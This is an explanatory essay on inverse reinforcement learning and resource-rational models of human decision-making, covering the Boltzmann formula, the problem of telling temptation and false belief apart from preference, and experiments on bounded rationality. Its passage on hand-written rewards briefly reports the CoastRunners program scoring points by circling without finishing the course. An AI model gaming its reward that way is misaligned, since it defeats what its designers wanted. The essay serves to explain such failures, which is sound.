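# Resource-rational models of human behaviour and the inference of human values

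## What does it mean to infer someone's values from behaviour?

Inferring someone's values from behaviour means working out what they want from what they do. Economists do this with purchases and job choices, and computer scientists write programs that do it with recorded actions. In machine learning, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and a program learns by trial and error how to score well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested that solving it could help a machine learn a skill from a skilled performer, or help a scientist find out what a natural system is optimising.

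People's behaviour reflects haste, temptation and bad information as well as what they want, so a program needs some model of human error before it can infer what people want from their actions. Resource-rational models are one proposal. They assume that a person uses the way of thinking that gives the best results once the time and effort it takes are counted against it. A simpler and far more common proposal treats error as random noise.

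### Why not write the values down, or copy the behaviour?

For many tasks, nobody can write the values down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver wants several things at once and it is hard to specify exactly how much of one is worth giving up for another. Hand-written reward functions also go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a program learned to crash round in circles, collecting a high score without finishing the course.

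With enough recordings, a program can learn a person's policy, a full description of what they do in every situation, without any theory of what they want. That is enough for some purposes, but not when the situation changes. In an experiment described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The version trained by imitation failed completely, because nothing it had copied applied to a two-legged body. The version with a recovered reward function could work out a new crawling gait, because the goal of moving forward still applied. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, argue that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

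This advantage depends on recovering the right reward function. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car could learn rewards that mix up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, and then drive badly in the countryside.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only allows a system to mimic that person. To do better than the person, the system must also know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predicting behaviour more accurately does not identify them. Christiano therefore considers modelling mistakes the main part of this problem.

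### Utility functions and planners

A utility function, called a "reward function" in machine learning, assigns each outcome or action a number representing how much the person wants it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) explains that early theorists of rational choice showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of such a function. Real people violate those axioms, so a model of their behaviour also has to describe how a utility function leads to a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process, including its skill and error, the planner. In symbols, p(R) = π, where R is the utility function, p the planner and π the policy.

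Predicting behaviour means using this equation to get π from R and p. Inferring values means working backwards from π to R, which is difficult because the observer doesn't know p either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observed behaviour can separate R from p without further assumptions. In practice, researchers assume a planner and solve for the utility function. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms assume one of three things: the person chooses optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or chooses as randomly as possible while still fitting certain observed averages (causal entropy maximisation).

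### The Boltzmann-rational model

In a Boltzmann-rational model the person chooses better options more often, with random error and no systematic bias. For a choice between two options A and B, the formula is

P(A) = exp(β·U(A)) / [exp(β·U(A)) + exp(β·U(B))]

where U is the utility function and exp is the exponential function. Dividing through by the top line gives a version that is easier to use:

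P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[U(A) − U(B)]))

Only the gap between the two utilities matters. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin. As β grows, the person picks the better option almost every time. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. With β = 1, the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With β = 3 it is about 95%. (Notation varies: Rawat and Rust write the noise as σ, which corresponds to 1/β, and keep the letter β for something else.)

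The logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals β times the utility gap, so an observer can estimate that product by counting choices. The observer cannot determine β and the gap separately from this one pair of options, because an erratic chooser with a large gap can choose A as often as a careful chooser with a small one.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions, and they interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust describe models in which the person always chooses optimally but responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. Under one standard assumption about how those circumstances vary, the resulting choice frequencies match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The formula therefore fits equally well whether the less frequent choice is a mistake or a sensible response to something unobserved.

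### The dieter and the bakery

A dieter passes a bakery on the way home from work. Over ten evenings, the dieter buys cake seven times and walks past three times. What does the dieter want?

Under a Boltzmann-rational model, the person prefers cake. The odds of choosing it are 7 to 3, so with β = 1, cake is worth log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 more than going without. Changing β does not reverse the preference, because random error can pull the frequency of the better option down towards one half but never below it. The option the person picks most often must therefore be the one they prefer.

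More data makes this worse. Suppose we start with equal odds that cake is worth 1 more than no cake and that it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of cake by about 2.7, and each abstention divides them by the same amount. Seven purchases in ten evenings leave the odds at about 55 to 1, and seventy in a hundred leave them at about 10^17 to 1. A bias in the same direction every evening accumulates over a long record instead of averaging out as random errors do.

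Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for two biases, temptation and false belief. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward or cost d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. An option can have one effect immediately and another one step later. Suppose a dieter with k = 1 will pass a cake counter after work. Eating cake brings 5 units of pleasure immediately and 8 units of regret one step later, and walking past is worth 0. At the counter, the dieter values the cake at 5 − 8/2 = 1. Three steps earlier, at the office, the dieter values it at 5/4 − 8/5 = −0.35. The dieter therefore leaves work intending to skip the cake but buys it at the counter.

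Ignorance can produce the same purchases. Suppose the dieter is perfectly patient but believes that the bakery's "light" cake carries a later harm of 4, when the true harm is 8. Cake again looks better by 1. In each case, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives a 73% chance of buying, close to the seven evenings in ten.

| The dieter | Cake's apparent value at the counter | Chance of buying | Cake's value with all effects counted in full | Useful help |
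|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes cake | 5 − 4 = 1 | 73% | 5 − 4 = 1 | have cake ready |
| gives in to temptation | 5 − 8/2 = 1 | 73% | 5 − 8 = −3 | suggest a route that avoids the bakery |
| misjudges the cake | 5 − 4 = 1 | 73% | 5 − 8 = −3 | tell the dieter what is in it |

An assistant with only the purchase record could not tell these three people apart, and help that suits one would annoy or harm another. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about their values.

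Other behaviour can help. If the dieter sometimes takes a longer way home that misses the bakery, this suggests they are avoiding temptation, since a cake lover would have little reason to take the detour. Evans and colleagues tested this kind of inference on a small simulated map with a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. Their agent ate at the doughnut shop in two of three episodes and took a roundabout path to the café in the other. A model with only random error inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The model that allowed for temptation assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café.

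That number is modest, and it rises if the modeller assumes that very noisy agents are less likely. The researchers also showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus 7 points) said that the agent preferred the café. This result does not rule out an even split, but it is evidence against the idea that people infer what someone values most from what that person chooses most often. If they did, we would expect a clear majority to say doughnuts. In another of the experiments, people who saw a single episode with no background explained it by false beliefs or plain preferences more often than by temptation. The standard of comparison throughout was human opinion about a simulated agent, and the researchers list finding a better standard as a priority.

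The table's fourth column also rests on the assumption that the later regret counts in full, so the dieter's judgment at the office overrides their judgment at the counter. Most dieters would probably agree with that, but the assumption did not come from the purchase record.

### Where this inference happens today

Inverse reinforcement learning works at a large scale in some narrow tasks. The biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. In self-driving research, Lu and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut safety failures by 38%. This is good evidence that copying drivers is not enough,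 but it is less informative about how well one can infer what drivers want.

Economists estimate preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with too little variation for past data to show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham, Rust and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Any doubts about the estimated preferences apply equally to these predictions.

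Developers of language models rely on a similar inference. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the one they think is better. The developers fit a reward function to many of these choices, commonly with the two-option formula above, and train the model to produce answers that score well. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the formula can only represent confidence as something they want, as in the cake example.

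In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating assistance as a game between a person and a robot. The person's reward function scores both players, but the robot does not know it at the start and has to learn it during the game.

Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked well enough in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally, and he expects them to work for driving from one place to another. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. The 2026 survey by Rawat and Rust gives little sign that the field has solved this problem. They note that people evidently are not perfect optimisers, since programs now beat every human at chess and Go, but they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise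 from a mistaken belief.

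## What is a resource-rational model, and in what sense is it normative?

Resource-rational models explain why a person sometimes misses the better option, whereas the Boltzmann formula only describes how often this happens. Thinking takes time, attention and memory that the person could use for something else, so it can make sense to settle for a quick method that sometimes goes wrong. In the notation p(R) = π, such a model is a proposal for the planner p. It predicts particular errors from particular demands on time, attention and memory, and an observer who knows those demands can try to allow for them before working out what the person wants.

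### From Simon to bounded optimality

Classical rational choice theory requires a person to take the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory doesn't account for the work of finding that action. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, mentions a bet on the millionth digit of π. The digit is mathematically determined, so by the classical standard a rational person would be willing to stake any sum of money on the right one.

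Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that a good way of deciding has to suit both the world and the mind that uses it. He proposed satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, that person can take it without looking at the remaining five. Simon also suggested treating the limits of a person's mind as part of the problem they face, along with external conditions such as prices and weather.

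Icard points out that Simon's term "bounded rationality" now has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the many ways people fall short of the classical ideal, and others for a different ideal that takes people's limits into account. Resource rationality belongs to the second tradition, although Simon distrusted the direction it took. In 1991 he wrote that the study of bounded rationality is not the study of optimisation, and he thought the mind's solutions to hard problems were often somewhat arbitrary.

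The psychologist John Anderson brought optimisation into the study of the mind with a method he called rational analysis (1990). The researcher specifies a goal and an environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about mental limits, derives the best behaviour, and compares it with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

Anderson's work showed why "as few as possible" was a problem. His ideal model of how people sort objects into categories had to consider every way of grouping the objects. Ten objects can already be grouped in 115,975 ways, and Anderson could not compute the model's predictions for realistic cases. He assumed instead that the mind commits to the best grouping it has found so far and builds on that. According to Icard, this shortcut was crucial for matching the data. For instance, it makes the final grouping depend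 on the order in which people see the objects, while in the ideal model the order has no effect.

Computer scientists had meanwhile defined the best behaviour for a limited machine. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) asked which program gets the best results on given hardware, a standard known as bounded optimality. One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail by using neural networks to read handwritten postcodes. It has several networks, and the more accurate ones are slower. If the next parcel arrives before the machine has dealt with the last one, the machine jams. When the time available is fixed and known, the machine should run the most accurate network that can finish in that time. When parcels arrive quickly or unpredictably, it can do better by running several fast networks in order of increasing accuracy, so that it has some answer ready whenever time runs out.

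Some program must be the best of those the machine can run, so the machine can always meet this standard in principle, though it may be unable to meet the standard of classical rationality.

### The definition

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. Leaving out the symbols for the person's brain and environment, which stay the same throughout, their definition of the best strategy h* is

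h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | s, h] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ) | s, h] }

Here H is the set of strategies that the person's brain can carry out, which may include counting and recalling but not exact probability calculations. The starting point s is what the person has observed and what they already believe. The utility function u scores the decision or judgment that the strategy produces, and E averages these scores because the same strategy can lead to different results.

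The cost depends on how long the strategy takes (t), which mental resources it uses or blocks in that time (ρ), and what a unit of those resources would be worth in other uses (λ). It is an opportunity cost because attention used for one decision is unavailable for the next. "Argmax" selects the strategy with the largest utility minus cost.

A resource-rational person does not always use shortcuts, as Lieder and Griffiths point out to a critic who had assumed otherwise. For example, a shopper might choose between grabbing the usual brand of crackers, which has an expected utility of 6 and takes no effort, and reading every label, which has an expected utility of 8 minus 3 for the effort. Grabbing the usual brand is better, by 6 to 5. If the stakes were ten times larger, as they might be for a car, and the effort of comparing still subtracted only 3, comparing would be better, by 77 to 60.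 Lieder and Griffiths add that someone who values scientific knowledge above everything else could rationally spend thousands of hours on astrophysics.

The definition seems to lead to a regress. If the shopper has to work out the best way of thinking before starting to think, that calculation also takes time and effort, and so does deciding whether to do it. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely solve the equation themselves. In their view, evolution, childhood development and experience have already done most of the optimization, and the person just applies the resulting rule. Icard answers that the equation is for evaluating strategies from outside, and the best strategy may well be not to think at all.

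Evolution and experience are also limited, so Lieder and Griffiths give a weaker definition as well. It uses a strategy's average performance across all the environments consistent with the available information, instead of its performance in the true environment. A person can meet this standard and still do badly in surroundings that neither they nor their ancestors have come across.

### Over-weighting extreme outcomes

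After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people became reluctant to fly. *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) cites a figure that 38% of Americans said the attacks made them less likely to travel overseas. Psychologists usually call this a bias, in which vivid events come to mind easily and so seem more probable than they are. A resource-rational model can explain why such events should come to mind easily.

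The explanation assumes that people estimate expected utility by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging them. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Vul and colleagues that a single imagined outcome is enough when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. The best number of outcomes to imagine rises with the stakes.

Suppose a trip is worth 10 if all goes well, but carries a 1% chance of a disaster worth −2,000. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1, so the traveller should stay at home. Suppose the traveller instead estimates the trip's value by imagining three outcomes, drawn according to their true probabilities, and averaging them. About 97% of the time, none of the three is a disaster, so the estimate is 10 and the traveller sets off. The other 3% of the time, the estimate is −660 or lower. The estimates are correct on average, but their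 variance is so high that they almost always lead to the wrong choice.

Statisticians deal with this by importance sampling, which means drawing the most important outcomes more often than they occur and giving each one less weight to compensate. If the traveller imagines a disaster half the time, each imagined disaster gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each normal trip a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A disaster then contributes −40 and a normal trip 19.8. The average is still −10.1, and one imagined disaster among the three is enough to make the estimate negative, so the traveller makes the right decision 87.5% of the time, up from 3%.

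The correction needs accurate weights, and errors in them cause bias. Suppose the traveller gives disasters twice the correct weight. This doesn't change the decision about the first trip. But suppose the disaster is milder, worth −400, so that the trip has an expected utility of 5.9. With accurate weights, each imagined disaster contributes −8 and each normal trip 19.8, so the traveller turns down this worthwhile trip only if all three imagined outcomes are disasters, which happens one time in eight. With the doubled weight, each disaster contributes −16, and the traveller stays at home whenever at least two of the three outcomes are disasters, which happens half the time. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would conclude from this even split that the traveller doesn't care whether they go.

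Lieder and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between bias and variance. When people imagine only a few outcomes, a biased method can outperform one that is right on average. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, develop this into a model called utility-weighted sampling, in which outcomes with more extreme utilities are more likely to come to mind. They use it to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen, along with several biases in risky choice and memory. However, in an experiment from *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned the odds from experience mostly gave rare events too little weight, and making the rare event extreme only reduced this tendency.

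### Choosing among three snacks

The number of outcomes the traveller imagined was fixed at three, but people can usually decide as they go whether to keep thinking and what to think about next. Researchers describe this with a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a series of choices in which each action changes the situation and brings a reward, which may be negative. What happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. In the metalevel version, the situation is the person's current beliefs and the actions are mental operations, each of which has a negative reward. One further action is to stop thinking and make the choice.

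Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, built such a model for people choosing between two or three snacks. At first the chooser does not know how much they would enjoy each one. Looking at a snack produces a noisy signal x of its true value, and the chooser updates the estimate for that snack only. If the estimate has mean μ and precision λ (one divided by the variance), and the signal's noise has variance σ², the new values are

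λ′ = λ + 1/σ²

μ′ = (λμ + x/σ²) / λ′

When the chooser stops looking, they take the snack with the highest estimated value. Their reward is that snack's true value minus a small penalty for each signal and an extra penalty each time they moved their eyes to another snack.

Callaway and colleagues estimated these quantities from recorded eye movements, measuring value in standard deviations across snacks. They estimated the noise at σ = 2.6, which makes a single signal weak evidence. A chooser who starts with a mean of 0 and a precision of 1, and receives a very favourable signal of 2, raises the estimate only to about 0.26. The model deducts about 0.004 for each signal, which they assumed took a tenth of a second. It deducts another 0.01 for moving the eyes, about as much as for looking at the same snack for a further quarter of a second.

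Looking at an option again is useful only if it could change the choice. Suppose crisps lead with an estimate of 1.0, followed by chocolate at 0.4 and raisins at −0.5, and all three estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that chocolate is really worth more than 1.0 is about 12%. For raisins it is about 0.1%, so there is little point in looking at them again. But if the chooser has hardly glanced at the raisins, the estimate for them might instead be 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The chance then rises to 19%, which makes the raisins worth looking at again even though they are still in third place.

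These percentages are only a guide, since the value of looking also depends on how much better the other snack might be and on how much time and effort further looking would take. Finding the exact optimal policy is impractical even for three snacks, so Callaway and colleagues approximated it. Under the resulting policy, the chooser mostly looks at the two snacks that seem best so far, or at whichever snack's value is most uncertain, and stops when more looking is unlikely to be worth the time and effort.

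The model still contains a Boltzmann formula, but Callaway and colleagues use it to choose what the person looks at next. In the end, the person always takes the snack with the highest estimated value. Someone who prefers chocolate can still end up with crisps after an unlucky run of signals.

The model also allows for a systematic error. In the best fit, choosers began with an expectation well below the actual average value of the snacks on offer. Looking at a good snack therefore tends to raise the chooser's estimate of it, while the estimate for a snack that gets little attention stays near that low starting point. A snack with an eye-catching wrapper could be chosen more often even if nobody liked it more. Under the Boltzmann-rational model of the previous section, those extra choices would be taken as evidence that people liked it more. An observer who also records where people look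 might be able to tell whether the extra choices came from attention or liking.

### When the cost is information

A modeller can list every mental operation involved in choosing a snack, and the mental effort each one takes, but this isn't feasible for most decisions. Another version of the theory leaves out the individual steps. It assumes that a person has some default behaviour, and that the mental effort a decision takes depends on how far the person departs from that default.

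Let δ(a) be the probability of action a by default and π(a) its probability after the person has thought about it. The size of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory:

D(π‖δ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/δ(a)]

It is zero if the person sticks to the default and grows as π moves away from it. The person then chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · D(π‖δ)

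where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and 1/β is the price of a unit of information. Take the cake lover from the previous section, for whom cake is worth 1 and no cake is worth 0. Let β = 1 and let the default be a coin toss.

| Chance of taking cake | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

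Always taking the cake gives the highest utility, but being that consistent costs too much. The best compromise is 73%, exactly the Boltzmann figure. To see why, let q be the chance of taking option A, and find where a small change in q makes no difference to the net value. The answer is

log[q/(1 − q)] = log[δ(A)/δ(B)] + β·[U(A) − U(B)]

If the default is a coin toss, the first term on the right is zero, which leaves the Boltzmann formula. For any number of options, the solution is π(a) ∝ δ(a)·exp(β·U(a)).

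So the same formula has a third interpretation, besides random error and the unseen circumstances that economists assume. In this interpretation, β is high when information requires few resources relative to what is at stake. We would therefore expect β to vary between situations, and Icard reports evidence that people's choices become less random when they have more time or more to gain.

A default matters more for inferring values when it isn't a coin toss. Suppose the cake lover's default, out of habit, is to walk past the bakery without buying anything nine evenings in ten. With β = 1 and the same liking for cake, the chance of buying it falls from 73% to 23%. This person now usually picks the option they like less, and an observer cannot separate habit from preference by counting purchases. Observing how purchases respond to a price change might separate them, because the new price would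 alter the utility gap without changing the habit, at least at first.

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman take the default to be the person's own average behaviour across all the situations that person meets. Icard illustrates their idea, policy compression, with a shopper who takes whichever box of crackers is at the top of the shelf. Tracking fewer differences between situations requires less information. In this model, actions the person has often chosen become more likely in the future, even where they are not the best, so the optimal solution includes some habit.

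Mattsson and Weibull argued from axioms for measuring mental effort by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They assumed that relabelling the options does not change the effort, that ruling out more options takes more effort, and that the effort of a decision made in stages is the sum of the efforts of the stages, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. Any continuous measure of effort that satisfies these conditions, and is zero only when behaviour stays at the default, is proportional to this divergence. Ortega and Braun argued for the same measure from physics, by relating the amount of information processed to the physical work that processing it requires.

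The relabelling axiom looks doubtful as a claim about human effort. It makes the cost depend only on probabilities, so going from even odds to certainty has the same cost, 0.69, whether the question is "cake or no cake?" or a difficult sum. But a single measure leaves modellers less room to invent costs that suit their data. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complained that resource-rational models of memory, attention and language each use a different kind of cost, and they recommended a limit on information as a common measure.

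### A method, a description and a standard

"People make the best use of limited resources" can be a working assumption, a factual claim or a basis for criticism. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Resource-rational analysis helps researchers decide which theories to test, because countless mental processes could produce any given behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths propose describing the problem a person faces, listing the available mental operations and the resources each one uses, deriving the best strategy, comparing its predictions with data, and revising the assumptions if necessary. In one case, a computer program derived the best strategy for choosing between several bets. It found one that psychologists had not described before, in which a person looks only at what each bet pays in the most probable event and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up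 experiment, people used this strategy in the situations where it was optimal.

That is a success for the method, even if people are not resource-rational in general. Lieder and Griffiths agree with one of their commentators that such successes can only show that the assumption is useful, not that it is correct. Revising the assumptions is also a weak point of the method. Icard warns that any behaviour is optimal under some analysis, and a researcher who adjusts the costs until the model fits may simply have found that analysis. Measuring the costs independently would help, as would testing the model on behaviour it was not designed to explain.

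The descriptive claim is that people think in close to the best way their resources allow. Lieder and Griffiths say they are optimistic about this claim but that it is too early to know whether it is true. They expect it to be least reliable where people have had little chance to adapt, such as in new environments, or where mistakes have few consequences.

Lieder and Griffiths take different positions within their article on whether resource rationality is a standard for judging people. Early on, they deny that they are offering "a new standard of normativity" and call the approach a methodological device. Later they describe it as "a more realistic normative standard" and suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality instead of from logic or probability theory.

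The two positions are compatible if the standard is conditional, and other passages support that reading. Lieder and Griffiths say that a strategy can serve as a norm only once researchers have measured the person's actual limits, so a strategy that is optimal only under limits the modeller made up does not qualify. They justify the standard with expected utility theory, arguing that a resource-rational mind is best because it gets the person as much utility as possible in the long run, given what that mind can do. They also want any verdict to be relative to the person's own goals, preferences, limits and surroundings.

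The standard applies to strategies across all the situations a person is adapted to, so a single bad decision does not show that someone fails to meet it. This protects the theory from easy counterexamples, but it means that whether someone meets the standard depends heavily on which situations are included. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may be better suited to the problems of our evolutionary past, such as finding our way and dealing with other people, than to memorising ten-digit numbers. Someone who forgets a phone number could then be resource-rational when judged against that past environment but not against the present one.

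Icard is more explicit about how little the standard assumes. He calls his conception of rationality thin because it concerns only whether a way of thinking leads to good results for the agent, and the theorist decides what counts as good. Which way of thinking is best therefore depends on that decision and on the agent's limits. Icard does not intend the theory to vindicate or criticise human reasoning.

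In one of Icard's examples, judges' sentences can drift towards a number the judges know to be random. A resource-rational model can explain this by supposing that they start from any available number and adjust it until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. He notes that we may still want to correct the behaviour in a courtroom, where accuracy should get more weight relative to effort than it does in the model.

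The utilities in Icard's framework need not be the agent's own. They can represent an experimenter's scoring rule, reproductive success, pleasure, the preferences revealed by choices, or what is objectively good. Any of these might work for explaining behaviour, but inferring values requires a utility function that represents what the person wants. To say that a utility function does this is to make a normative assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation alone cannot establish. If evolution did the optimising, as Lieder and Griffiths believe it often did, the utility that best explains a habit may be reproductive success. For example, a strong taste for sugar could have been close to optimal for ancestors who seldom found any. An assistant that inferred a dieter's values from that taste would stock the house with cake, even though the dieter wants to avoid it.

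## Do people actually behave resource-rationally?

An observer who infers values with a resource-rational model assumes that people come reasonably close to making the best use of their time and attention. To test this assumption, researchers need a task in which they can watch people gather information, charge them for it, and compute the best strategy.

### A betting game with 2,368 players

In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. Each of the 2,368 participants played 20 rounds of a betting game. Each round offered six bets and showed four possible outcomes with their probabilities. What each bet would pay in each outcome was hidden, but the player could click on any of these 24 payoffs to see it, usually for a fee. The order of the clicks reveals the player's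 strategy, and the researchers know how much each click cost.

The researchers created 50 versions of the game by varying the fee, the size of the payoffs, and how much more likely one outcome was than the others. For each version, a learning algorithm searched for the best sequence of clicks by solving a metalevel Markov decision process, as in the snack model in the previous section.

People used the same four strategies as the algorithm. The first was to reveal nearly everything, and the second was to compare all six bets on the most likely outcome alone. The third and quickest, described in the previous section, was to take the first bet that paid enough on the most likely outcome. The fourth began the same way but then checked the most promising bets on the second most likely outcome. Psychologists had not described the last two before. People also adapted as the algorithm predicted.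 They clicked less and used the quickest strategy more when the fee rose, and they focused on one outcome when it was much more likely than the rest.

But people won only 57.1% as many points as the algorithm and made 3.80 fewer clicks per round. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to choosing the wrong strategy for the round. More than half of that 63% came from rounds in which people bet at random when they should have looked at something first. The researchers attribute another 7% of the shortfall to carrying out the right strategy badly, and 7% to picking the wrong bet after revealing the payoffs.

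The remaining 23% is harder to interpret. Clicking and reading take effort, which the fee doesn't include. Krueger and colleagues therefore added an extra penalty per click to their model, just large enough to make it click as little as people did. This penalty could explain 23% of the shortfall, but they acknowledge that people may instead gather less information than they should.

### Where the figure of 88% comes from

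Lieder's doctoral thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality* (2018), reports that human decision-making is on average "at most 88% as resource-rational as it could be". The figure comes from one experiment in which 100 people played a similar game with seven bets and a fee of one cent per click. Players had to spend at least 30 seconds on each round, so hurrying saved them little time. The maximum payoff was either 25 cents or $9.99, and in half the rounds one outcome had a probability of at least 85%.

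Lieder divided people's average winnings, after fees, by the winnings of the best strategy his algorithm could find. The last column of the table, a further calculation from his design, gives the expected winnings of someone who never clicks and picks a bet at random.

| Payoffs | One outcome much likelier? | People | Algorithm | People as a share of algorithm | Random bet, no clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
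| up to $0.25 | no | $0.11 | $0.13 | 84.6% | $0.13 |
| up to $0.25 | yes | $0.14 | $0.16 | 87.5% | $0.13 |
| up to $9.99 | no | $5.78 | $6.42 | 90.0% | $5.00 |
| up to $9.99 | yes | $7.22 | $7.77 | 92.9% | $5.00 |

The four percentages average 88.8%. Lieder writes "at most" because the algorithm only approximates the best strategy. A better one would win more, and people's share would be smaller. (Elsewhere in the thesis he gives the figure as about 85%.)

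The last column makes 88% look less impressive. Every payoff in this game is positive, so someone who bet at random without clicking would still score about 81% on Lieder's measure. In the first row, people did worse than a random bet because they paid for information worth less than a cent. In the last row, they achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement over a random bet. The percentage depends heavily on how much a player can win without thinking, so it is not a general measure of human rationality and can't be compared directly with the 57.1% from the larger experiment.

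Lieder's click data are better evidence that people think in roughly the way the model describes. His resource-rational model best explained the clicks of 64 of the 100 participants. A rival model, in which people consider only the next step, did best for 22, and random clicking did best for 14.

People may also get closer to the best strategy with practice. In another of Lieder's experiments, two strategies always recommended opposite choices, and the right strategy varied from trial to trial. Participants chose what the right strategy recommended 70.4% of the time in the first ten trials and 80.4% in the last ten. Lieder concludes that we should judge people's rationality by how well they improve with experience, although he notes that the participants might have found a single strategy that worked for both kinds of trial.

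### Costs chosen after the fact

The invisible cost per click illustrates Icard's warning that a modeller can adjust the costs until the model fits. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Rahnev (2020) argues that for most laboratory tasks it isn't hard to find assumptions that make behaviour look almost rational. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. A modeller can fit these choices by assuming either that people make the best decision from a distorted impression of the probabilities or that they make a poor decision from a more accurate one.

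The information-cost model of the previous section has an extreme form of this problem. For a choice between two options, the modeller can adjust both the person's default behaviour and β. If someone buys cake on 23% of evenings, some default makes this optimal, however much or little the person likes cake. Other defaults would make 5% or 60% optimal, so no single frequency can be evidence against the model.

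The model becomes testable if the modeller fixes these numbers before collecting new data. Suppose people choose the better of two options 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 1. With a coin toss as the default, this gives β = 1, and the model predicts that they will choose the better option 95% of the time when the utilities differ by 3. If they do so only 80% of the time, at least one of the model's assumptions about the cost, the default or the person is wrong. The modeller could still fit this result by assuming a higher information cost in the second set of choices, but would need independent evidence that the cost was higher.

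Rahnev compares decisions with running. Almost any healthy adult will sprint if asked to run 60 metres and jog if asked to run 1,000, so people clearly adapt to their limits. This doesn't show that they jog at the best possible pace. To test that, we would have to measure how quickly their muscles tire. Similarly, Rahnev wants models of decisions to specify every limit in advance and leave nothing to adjust afterwards. He says very few published models meet this standard.

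The click fee helps with this, since the experimenters set it themselves. They could also measure the effort of clicking in a separate task, for instance by asking how much people would pay to have a computer reveal the payoffs for them. If that price were too low to explain the missing clicks, we could conclude that people were looking at too few payoffs. A similar check would be useful for any new resource-rational explanation, such as the one for reading in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

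Lieder and Griffiths reply that their method guards against invented limits, because it requires evidence for any limit a modeller assumes. They concede that this evidence is hard to find, because poor performance could result from a bad strategy, a tight limit or both. One solution they endorse is to assume that the strategy is the best available and infer the limits from that assumption. That may be a good way to study limits, but researchers can't then use the same data to test whether the strategy was the best available. Lieder and Griffiths also think it plausible that researchers publish the models that work and quietly abandon the others, though they have seen no evidence of this.

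### When people move in the wrong direction

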